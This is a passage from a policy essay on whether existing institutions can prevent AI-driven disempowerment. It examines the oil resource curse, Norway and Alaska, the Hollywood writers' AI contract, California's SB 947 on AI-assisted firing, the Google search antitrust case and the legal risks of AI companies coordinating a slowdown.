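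The size of the effect is less certain. In one of their models, an increase of about $2,600 in yearly oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy within the oil-producing countries after 1984. They admit that they cannot prove nationalization was the cause.

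The AI industry now looks more like the oil industry of the 1950s, when private companies kept most of the profits. If the political danger from oil came when governments nationalized the industry and took over the money, then trying to solve the problem of AI by taxing it and redistributing the money carries a political risk of its own. Leaving the money with the companies would not help people either.

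Later research has not ended the dispute. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy worldwide, though the strength of the association varied a lot between regions and institutions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on several measures of democracy. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found evidence of a curse when they did not control for countries' pre-existing institutions.

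Researchers agree more on a narrower claim, that oil helps dictatorships survive. Ross (2015) called the evidence for it robust in a review of the field. He had taken a side in the debate he was reviewing, but Schmoll and Swenson reach a similar position in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*. They see no consensus that a political resource curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil income makes dictatorships less likely to become democracies but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies.

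The economic part of the resource curse has weaker support than the political part. In *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015) reviewed 33 studies and found little overall evidence that natural resources slow growth. Drago and Laine rely on both parts, but the argument about disempowerment depends only on the political one.

### Norway kept its taxes

Norway was already a rich and stable democracy when the Ekofisk oil field was discovered in 1969. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who credits the country's success to what it had before the oil: a capable bureaucracy with little corruption, courts that worked and a press that watched the government.

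Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves much of the money in a fund that invests abroad. Under a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at about 3% a year. When Drago and Laine wrote, the fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Politicians have mostly resisted spending it faster, even though doing so could have won them many elections.

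Norway is good evidence for the skeptics, because its voters and officials resisted the constant temptation of enormous oil revenue for decades. Drago and Laine accept that good government alone let Norway escape the resource curse. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. Guyana, which has weaker institutions and began producing oil in 2019, is a newer test. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts, although it is early to judge.

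However, the Norwegian state still depends on its people for all of its staff and most of its income, even though oil provides a large part of the budget. Most adults have jobs, and the government taxes their wages and adds a 25% tax to most of what they buy. Norway shows that good institutions can manage a windfall while the state still needs its people.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska tried paying every resident a share of its oil proceeds, as many people now propose doing with the proceeds of AI. In 1969, the state sold drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay for $900 million and spent the money within a few years. Many residents felt they had little to show for it. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature cannot spend.

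Governor Jay Hammond wanted the fund to pay residents directly so they would have a personal reason to defend it from politicians. In 1980, the legislature created a dividend and abolished the state income tax. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 for each eligible resident, including children.

Hammond's plan worked for a long time. In 1999, the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no. But the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to under $30 in early 2016, which left the state with a deficit of more than $3 billion. Governor Bill Walker proposed bringing back the income tax, but the legislature did not pass it. Walker then vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, so residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. A family of four lost roughly $4,100, regardless of its income.

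State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued because Walker had not followed the state law that set out how to calculate the dividend. In 2017, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them because the state constitution forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for dividends paid out of it. The legislature therefore has to decide each year how much to spend on the dividend rather than on schools, roads and everything else in the budget, and the governor can veto the dividend.

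Voters were angry. Walker dropped his re-election campaign shortly before the 2018 vote, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay full dividends and make up for the earlier cuts. A full dividend in 2019 would have been about $3,000. To afford it, Dunleavy tried to cut spending deeply on the state university and health care, and opponents started a campaign to recall him. He restored some of the money, and the legislature settled on a dividend of $1,606.

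Meanwhile, legislators had passed a law in 2018 that lets them draw about 5% of the fund's value each year but doesn't fix how much of that goes to residents. High oil prices helped raise the dividend to $3,284 in 2022. That year, voters re-elected Dunleavy, but about 70% of them rejected a constitutional convention where some supporters of the dividend had hoped to guarantee it. In 2025, the dividend was $1,000 again, worth less than a third of the first one after inflation.

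Skeptics can fairly say that this is democracy at work. Elected politicians moved the money from dividends to services that residents also wanted. Voters who disliked this could elect someone else, and they did, but they also disliked the cuts to services that followed.

But the dividend itself gave Alaskans no leverage. Refusing it would only save the state money, so they couldn't use it to put pressure on the state as taxpayers can by refusing to pay. Unlike shareholders, residents can't sell their claim on the fund. Hammond hoped self-interest would make people defend the fund. Self-interest did help end Walker's career, but the full payment never became the rule again. Most Alaskans could absorb the loss because they had wages. People who lived entirely on such a payment would fight much harder to keep it and would lose much more if they failed.

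### The people an oil state still needs

In the autumn of 1978, oil workers in Iran went on strike against the shah, and by the end of the year the country had stopped exporting oil. The shah had spent much of the oil money on his army, but the army didn't save him, because conscripts deserted and in February 1979 the generals declared that it would stay neutral. His government had so much oil revenue that it hardly needed taxes, but it still depended on oil workers and soldiers.

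A similar strike failed in Venezuela, which had been an electoral democracy since 1958. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company stopped work to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them, restarted production with the remaining staff and replacements, and used the revenue to build support. Over the next two decades, he and his successor dismantled free elections. Venezuela is an exception to the finding that oil does no harm to democracies on average. The strike's failure suggests that workers lose their power over a government once it can replace enough of them.

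The Gulf monarchies replace their citizens on a larger scale by importing workers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. These workers are essential, but rulers can deport them, so they have little political influence. The citizens mostly live well, with public jobs and generous benefits, but they also have little influence. This is close to relative disempowerment, though these citizens didn't have a democracy to begin with.

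Today's rich democracies would be in a much better position to handle AI revenue because, like Norway, they already have courts, parties and voters who expect governments to obey them. The evidence from oil gives little reason to think that a new source of revenue would destroy those institutions by itself. But AI could also replace taxpayers, striking workers and conscripts, and no oil state has shown whether institutions like Norway's would survive that.

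## Labor policy: the Hollywood writers' contracts and California's law on firing by AI

Venezuela's oil strike failed because Chávez found enough other people to run the company. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly because they feared that studios would soon need hardly anyone to write scripts, and they won rules on AI in their contract. In 2026, California's unions won a law that forbids employers to rely solely on software to decide whom to fire. The terms of the contract and the law determine how much either would help if employers no longer needed most of their staff.

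### What the writers won by striking

About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on May 2, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The WGA negotiates a single contract with an alliance of the major studios, streaming services and networks.

The guild had asked for three rules: AI would not write or rewrite scripts, AI text would not count as source material, and nobody would train AI on members' work. The studios rejected these and offered yearly meetings about technology. After a strike that lasted 148 days, according to Vice, they accepted the first two demands in some form, but not the ban on training.

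During the strike, writers went almost five months without pay from the studios, as did many camera operators, drivers and caterers who had no say in it. Kevin Klowden of the Milken Institute, a think tank, estimated the economic damage at about $5 billion, though some of that came from the actors' strike, which began in July. The guild estimated that the contract was worth $233 million a year to its members, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike and $429 million for what the guild had asked for.

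In its summary of the contract, the WGA (2023) writes that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". This is mainly a rule about pay and credit rather than a ban on AI scripts. "Literary material" is the contract's term for what a writer produces, and the guild's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (WGA, 2026), explains that AI text does not count. A studio that gives a writer an AI screenplay therefore has to treat the writer as the script's first author and can't pay only the lower fee for a rewrite.

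The rule takes away much of what a studio could save by having AI write a rough draft and hiring someone to fix it. It is weaker against a studio that gets a usable script from AI and hires no writer, because there is then no writer's fee or credit to protect.

Under the other AI clauses, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. Studios must also disclose when material they give a writer contains AI-generated text. The guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids using writers' material to train AI. That is much weaker than a ban, particularly since studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission.

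The contract clause that affects jobs most directly sets a minimum number of writers for a television series, and it doesn't mention AI. The minimum is three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more, unless one person writes every episode. A studio has to hire these writers even if software could do some of their work. But the clause applies only when the studio decides to make a series.

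### How long a studio could hold out

A strike works by costing the employer more than meeting the workers' demands would. AI can weaken strikes well before its writing is as good as people's.

In a made-up example that ignores all other costs, a studio earns 100 a month from its shows and pays its writers 20, which leaves 80. The writers want a raise that would cost the studio 5 a month for three years, or 180 in total. If the studio has no shows without the writers' scripts, each month of a strike costs it 80, so a strike of more than about two months costs more than the raise. If the studio can use AI scripts during the strike, it earns less from those shows because audiences like them less, but it also saves the writers' pay.

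| Monthly earnings from AI scripts | Studio's monthly loss in a strike | Months until the strike costs more than the raise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 2.25 |
| 40 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 70 | 10 | 18 |
| 80 | 0 | Never |

If the AI shows earn 70, the writers would have to go without pay for a year and a half. If the shows earn 80, the studio loses nothing however long the writers strike. The shows then earn a fifth less than the writers' shows did, but the studio saves at least that much by not paying the writers.

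Studios could hold out during the 2023 strikes without AI scripts because they had finished shows in stock and films in their libraries. In July, Netflix raised its forecast of that year's free cash flow from $3.5 billion to $5 billion, partly because the strikes had reduced its spending. But a stock of finished shows runs out, and viewers expect new ones.

The writers also had help from other unions' members. Many unionized truck drivers refused to cross their picket lines, and in July the actors' strike stopped most of the productions that already had scripts. If AI could also replace actors and drivers, the writers would lose their allies' leverage as well as their own.

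Copyright law gives studios a reason to keep hiring people that doesn't depend on how well AI writes. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. A studio that filmed a script written entirely by AI might be unable to stop a competitor from filming the same script. Skeptics could cite this as an existing rule that protects human work by accident. However, a studio might satisfy the rule by having one person substantially revise an AI script in place of the six people who used to do the writing, and Congress could change the law if enough companies asked.

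Another gap in the guild's contract is that it binds only the companies that sign it. A new company could refuse to sign and make films from AI scripts. If those films sold well, the companies that had signed would be under pressure to use AI scripts too, or lose business.

### Fewer jobs and a quieter renewal

The contract did not stop jobs from disappearing. The guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. The strike took up part of that season, but the industry was also shrinking. The cable channel FX, which counts new scripted series each year, found 599 in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Streaming companies had spent heavily to attract subscribers and then came under pressure to make a profit. These figures do not show that AI replaced writers, and the decline began too early for AI to be a likely main cause.

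The lost jobs still affected the next negotiations. Studios fund writers' health insurance by contributing a percentage of writers' pay, so the health fund receives less money when writers work less. The WGA (2026) reports in its summary of the 2026 contract that the industry's contraction had reduced the number of jobs and left more writers relying on coverage they had earned in earlier years. The guild made the fund a priority and won at least $280 million in new money from the studios over four years, but members had to accept higher premiums and a higher earnings threshold for coverage.

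This time the two sides reached what Fortune (2026) called a surprise agreement within weeks, without a strike, and 90% of the members who voted approved it. Minimum pay rises by an average of about 2.6% a year over four years, compared with about 4.2% a year over three years under the 2023 contract. The smaller increase may reflect weaker leverage in a shrinking industry, but the writers also gave up part of the raise to support the health fund, so the comparison doesn't show whether they lost leverage.

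The AI clauses from 2023 remain in force. The main addition requires a studio to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' scripts, or the shows made from them, for training a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for the writers, but the contract doesn't entitle the writers to any payment. *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, in TheWrap, cites people familiar with the talks who said the studios did not want to fix a payment in this round.

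The new contract runs until May 1, 2030, a year longer than usual. That secures the AI rules for four years, but writers must wait that long to strike for better ones. After the contract expires, federal labor law requires the studios to keep most of its terms while they bargain. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the studios can impose their last offer, and the writers' main response would be another strike. By then the studios may be much closer to the bottom row of the table.

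### A veto and a narrower bill

A statute can protect people who have no union and could not organize a strike. California's Legislature passed such a bill, Senate Bill 7 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it.

The bill covered automated decision systems, software that assists or replaces human judgment about people by giving a score, classification or recommendation. A warehouse might use one to rank its staff by speed. Such tools are common. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for algorithmic management.

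SB 7 would have required employers to warn workers before using such a system for almost any decision about their jobs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* lists what the Assembly had already cut from the bill, including workers' right to appeal a decision and their right to sue. It also reports that the state's Labor Commissioner expected to need at least $570,000 a year for enforcement, and more if there were "more than a few dozen" complaints. A few dozen would be a small number in a state where nearly 17 million people work for wages or salaries.

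Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. In his veto message (California Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025), he agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted employers to be able to reward staff based on customer ratings, and preferred to first see how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked. Business interests had made similar complaints, and in *Veto Request*, Republican state senator Choi (2025) had urged Newsom to reject the bill because it would regulate low-risk tools and treat independent contractors as workers.

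McNerney promised a new proposal "without undue burdens on businesses", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, and then introduced Senate Bill 947. The state labor federation again sponsored the bill, and the California Nurses Association and other groups supported it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce led a broad coalition of industry groups against it. The California Farm Bureau also announced its opposition in *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026).

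Legislators repeatedly narrowed the bill. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an early version let workers sue for damages and a later one did not. Legislators also dropped coverage of "deactivation", when a delivery or ride-hailing app locks a driver out, and replaced "worker" with "employee", which left out independent contractors. App drivers are among the people most likely to be managed by software, so these changes excluded some of those who needed the bill most. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

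| | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need human review | Discipline, firing and deactivation | Discipline and firing |
| Notice before use | Yes, for most decisions about a job, including hiring | No |
| Notice after a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Forbidden | Allowed |
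| Worker's access to data | A copy of 12 months of data | A description of the data |
| Worker's right to sue | No | No |

### What an employer must do before firing someone

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on July 1, 2027. It forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

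In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A manager opens the file and finds that the employee was on legally protected leave. The employer then can't use the software's finding as a reason to fire the employee.

An employee who is fired after the manager confirms the finding gets a written notice. It must state that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data the software used, and the employer can't retaliate against anyone for asking.

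The human review may be cursory. The statute lets the reviewer use the same data that the software used, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reported that reviewers must provide their own evidence. A manager who looks at the same numbers for five minutes and reaches the same conclusion might comply. The statute also does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so courts will have to decide when an employer needs a reviewer.

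The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation. Once they show that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This makes enforcement easier, because employees rarely know how their employer reached a decision.

California's law will probably save some people from losing their jobs by mistake, but it won't have much effect on how many jobs there are. If reviewing a case takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, complying costs about $100 per dismissal, far less than the salary an employer saves by automating the job. The law also doesn't stop executives from deciding to replace 300 clerks with software, because no automated system made that decision.

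Newsom also signed Senate Bill 951, which addresses such layoffs. Large employers in California already have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. From January 2027, if automation is a substantial cause, they must also state which jobs and tasks they are automating and with what kind of technology. These notices must begin with the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement", and the state will publish summaries of them, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Employers can still go ahead with the layoffs, but the notices should make it easier for voters and legislators to see how many jobs AI is replacing, which they need to know before any larger response.

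### The jobs that young people don't get

California's laws deal with people who already have jobs, but the best evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns people trying to get one.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University study the payroll records of millions of American workers. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in the first version a year earlier. The update's title begins with "No Widespread Displacement" because the effect is concentrated among the young.

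A gap of 19% can come partly from growth in other jobs, so employers may have cut fewer than 19% of the exposed jobs. If 100 young people worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs at first, the gap would be 19% whether those numbers changed to 81 and 100 or to 89 and 110.

Some economists think remote work is the real cause. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which people can do from home. New employees learn a lot by sitting next to experienced ones, so when experienced staff stay at home, beginners become more expensive to train and employers hire fewer of them. This would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect. The 2025 version of the Stanford study also found the pattern in occupations that people can't easily do from home, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it.

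Wu (September 2026) finds no spike in unemployment among graduates, which makes it unlikely that AI has already pushed large numbers of them out of work altogether. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café is employed, and one who goes back to university isn't looking for work, so neither counts as unemployed.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment fell in American firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. If that is typical, neither of the new laws will apply to most of the decline. An applicant who never gets an offer has no dismissal for a human to review, and an employer that stops recruiting doesn't have to file a layoff notice. Nor can people strike against a company that never hired them. SB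 7 would at least have required employers to tell applicants when software was involved in hiring, but SB 947 doesn't cover hiring.

### Did labor policy respond in time?

Skeptics can fairly say that these responses came early. British workers waited decades for the vote and pensions, whereas Hollywood's writers had AI rules in their contract within a year of ChatGPT's release. California's Legislature acted before mass job losses and took only one more year to pass a bill after the veto. The people affected noticed the problem, organized and gained something by doing so, without a new institution to handle disempowerment.

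Proponents can reply that the measures guarantee workers a procedure but don't protect their bargaining power. This is largely true of California's law, which gives employees a reviewer, a notice and a description of their data, but no say in whether their employer automates their work. It is less true of the writers' contract, which raised pay, set minimum staffing and made partial replacement less profitable. But the writers won those terms by striking, and they may have to strike again to keep them.

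The contract is therefore stronger than the law but less durable. Employees don't have to strike to keep SB 947, which will remain in force until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down, even if employers no longer need most of the people it covers. Unions could get stronger terms into statutes while they still have leverage, much as nineteenth-century workers used a temporary threat to win a lasting right to vote. So far, the terms they have won in California's statutes are weak, and each compromise with employers made them weaker. The unions' influence over legislators also depends partly on dues, which members pay out of their wages.

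A democracy can legislate for more than procedure, as Germany has. Employees there can elect a works council, and an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors their behavior or performance, so the council can block such a system without a strike. It has less power over job cuts. It can force the employer to negotiate compensation for mass layoffs but can't forbid them. A company that automated all of its jobs would have no works council, because it would have no employees to elect one.

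## Competition law: the Google search case

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, deals with companies that dominate a whole market, while the writers' contract and California's new law protect employees from their own employer. Skeptics rely on competition law to stop a few AI companies from gaining lasting control of the economy. Its most important recent test is the American government's case against Google over internet search. While the case was under way, generative AI, which writes text and makes images, became a serious competitor to search engines.

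### More than five years from complaint to remedy

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on October 20, 2020, and a larger group of states filed a similar suit in December. They accused Google of illegally protecting its monopoly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine. Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021 and paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

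American law allows a company to have a monopoly if it won it with a better product. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on August 5, 2024, that Google had broken the law by keeping its monopoly through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine. Search engines improve with use, because records of what people search for and click on help engineers rank the results. The contracts kept Google's rivals from getting enough of this data to catch up. Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

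Mehta set out the remedies on September 2, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google can no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its AI products. Under the court's *Final Judgment* (2025), default deals must expire after a year, and Google must give qualified competitors part of its index of the web and some of its data about users' searches. Competitors can also license Google's search results for five years and show them to their own users, for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year. The limit then falls, so they have to build search engines of their own.

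These rules took effect on February 3, 2026, more than five years after the complaint, and last for six years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* notes that many people in the industry had waited more than 15 years for a remedy. As of May, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google still did not have to share any data, because nobody had settled the privacy safeguards, the license terms or which companies qualified.

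### Why the judge did not break Google up

The government also wanted Google to sell Chrome and stop paying for default placement. Mehta refused both requests.

He declined to force a sale of Chrome because he found too little evidence that Google owed its dominance to the illegal contracts rather than to a better product. Chrome also depends on Google's infrastructure, so he expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky". The benefit looked small too, since the government's own economist estimated that a sale would move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

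The economist thought a ban on payments could move 31%, but Mehta considered that estimate speculative. He thought Apple might keep Google as the default for free, saving Google billions, because Apple's customers prefer Google. Mozilla feared that losing the payments could put its Firefox browser out of business. Mehta admitted that allowing the payments could weaken his other remedies and offered to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

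The judge wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". At the first trial, in 2023, no witness had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. By the hearing on remedies in 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to look up with a search engine. The Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and said he thought chatbots were probably the reason.

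Mehta made his remedies broader but also milder because of AI. He allowed AI companies to qualify for Google's data, and he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's chatbot, Gemini. But investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, which made AI companies better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been for decades. This gave him a reason not to ban the payments and "to allow market forces to do the work".

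Both sides are now asking an appeals court to change the result. Google argues that it won its customers fairly, and that AI companies are succeeding without its data and should not receive it. The states still want to ban the payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

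In November 2026, the technical committee that helps oversee the remedies told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). It added that Google could share them while blocking "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answer on pages it has just retrieved. That restriction would make the results much less useful to a chatbot company. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If Google wins, it will no longer have to share its data, and if it loses, it can still turn to the Supreme Court.

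### Do early leads last?

Goldstein and Salib argue that markets usually wear down early advantages, because an owner who hoards a scarce resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. They point out that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. When markets don't wear down a company's lead, they write, democracies can break the company up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

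Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil by around 1880. The government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts. By then, competitors had already reduced its share to roughly two-thirds, partly because prospectors had found new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere. U.S. Steel is an even better example of markets weakening a dominant company, because competitors kept taking its customers for decades after the government lost its case against the company in 1920.

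The Google case gives the skeptics some more support. Administrations of both parties pursued the case against one of the world's richest companies, and the government won. Google loosened its contracts before Mehta ordered it to. Most importantly, companies that barely existed in 2020 now offer many people another way to find information, the kind of substitute Goldstein and Salib would expect.

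But Google's share grew for a decade before that, and when Mehta chose the remedies, no rival had yet taken any of it. Courts have also become much more reluctant to break companies up. In September 2026, another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused to make Google sell parts of its advertising business after ruling that it had illegal monopolies there too, as Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* recounts. The last American monopoly on the scale of Standard Oil to be broken up was the telephone company AT&T, which agreed to the breakup in 1982.

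Chatbots may also replace one dominant company with another. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. Witnesses told Mehta that competition between AI companies was the fiercest they had ever seen, so this lead may not last. If it does, and courts again take five years to respond, OpenAI could meanwhile use it to gain power in other markets and in politics, where AI companies already spend heavily.

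Even the breakup of Standard Oil did little to reduce the power of its owners. Each shareholder received shares in all of the new companies. The shares then rose in value, and Rockefeller became much richer.

### How competition can speed up automation

The proponents think even a faster and tougher competition law would address the wrong problem. It can shift power from one company to others, but gradual disempowerment is about people losing power to AI across all companies. Kulveit and colleagues think competition itself pushes companies to replace people, as it did the hammer maker. If they are right, companies in a more competitive market could automate faster.

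Suppose two companies process claims for health insurers, and each has a monopoly in its own region. Software can assess a claim for $6. The first company also has a person check every decision, which costs another $3, while the second relies on the software alone. Both charge $15 per claim. A competition authority then opens both regions to both companies. The second company cuts its price to $8, and the first has to match it.

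| | Price per claim | Profit with human review | Profit without human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regional monopolies | $15 | $6 | $9 |
| Open competition | $8 | –$1 | $2 |

As a monopolist, the first company can afford to give up a third of its possible profit to keep its reviewers. Under competition, it loses $1 on every claim if it keeps them, so it must dismiss the reviewers or close. The authority has cut the insurers' costs almost in half, and people no longer check the claims.

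A monopoly wouldn't necessarily protect people either, because it would also earn $3 more per claim by dismissing its reviewers, and most owners would probably take the money. Competition can also preserve human work that customers value. If insurers would pay $11 for a reviewed claim and $8 for an unreviewed one, the first company would make the same profit as the second. But the patient, who suffers when software wrongly rejects a claim, is not the company's customer.

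Research on earlier technologies suggests that competition often speeds up their adoption. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that European firms adopted more information technology and filed more patents when they faced more competition from Chinese imports. Other economists have found that very strong competition can discourage innovation, because firms no longer expect to profit from it. This matters less for the proponents' argument, since a firm that buys existing AI to cut its costs need not invent anything.

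Skeptics could give a better answer, that the law can regulate all competitors in the same way. If it required human review of every claim, both companies would have costs of $9. Competition might then push the price down to $11 instead of $8, and neither company would lose business by keeping its reviewers, because its rival would have to keep them too. However, the rule protecting the reviewers' jobs would be a labor or safety rule, with the same weaknesses as California's law on firing by software.

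### Harm to consumers and harm to citizens

American courts generally judge business conduct by its effect on consumer welfare, which covers prices, quality, choice and innovation. *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), by the legal scholar Robert Bork, did much to popularize this standard. Economists often measure the benefit to consumers as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price. In the example above, an insurer willing to pay $16 per claim gains $1 per claim from the monopolist and $8 under competition. The reviewers' lost jobs don't count under this standard, and the patients' loss counts only if the court considers it part of the quality of the service.

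Mehta used this reasoning when he refused to ban Google's payments. He cited a study of what would happen if Bing, Microsoft's search engine, became the default in desktop browsers. It estimated that Google would lose much of its market share, but that consumer surplus would fall sharply because many people who prefer Google would never change the setting. This is a good reason for caution for a judge who has to protect consumers, but it doesn't address whether one company should have so much influence over what people read.

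Antitrust law also protects workers. For example, employers who compete for staff cannot agree to hold down wages or to avoid hiring each other's employees. But these protections only help people employers still want to hire.

Some scholars want competition authorities to consider democracy as well. In two essays for the website ProMarket, Makris and Lubinski argue that large technology companies act as private regulators because they decide which apps people can install and which political posts they see. Makris and Lubinski propose a "consumer-citizen welfare standard". Authorities would still consider prices and quality but also ask whether a company's conduct makes people dependent on it, hinders workers from organizing or gives it control over public debate. They suggest measuring dependence by, for example, the share of a firm's sales that goes through a single platform.

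Makris and Lubinski describe a Dutch merger as a step in this direction. The publisher DPG Media could buy the broadcaster RTL Nederland only after accepting conditions that protect the diversity of media content. But they recognize that their proposal could leave unelected experts to make political choices in the name of democracy, so they want parliaments and courts to supervise those experts closely.

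This standard would cover some of what the proponents fear, such as a company using AI to control what voters read. It would do less about the gradual replacement of people in a competitive market. A hundred small firms could each replace their staff with AI without being dominant or merging, so a competition authority would have little reason to intervene.

### Can AI companies agree to slow down?

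If competition forces companies to move faster than they want, they could try to agree on a slower pace. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something like this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both companies committed to accepting the evaluators, which either company can do alone.

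The coordination is legally much riskier. The government sued Google under the monopoly provisions of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The act also forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay new models or limit the computing power they use for training, a court could well see this as an agreement to restrict output.

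The companies could not defend the agreement just by arguing that it makes AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule that stopped them from competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the law assumes that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise. The two claims companies in the example would therefore take a legal risk by agreeing with each other to keep their human reviewers.

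Antitrust officials have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled by promising not to conspire in this way. AI companies could likewise use an agreed slowdown to protect their lead and keep prices high. But officials can also use antitrust law against companies that want stricter standards. In 2019, the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to limit emissions more than federal rules were expected to require. It dropped the investigation a few months later.

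AI companies have several safer options. Each can slow down by itself, although it may lose business to the others. They can usually share safety research and develop common standards, as long as they don't use them to fix prices or exclude competitors. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers or competitors could still sue for three times their losses.

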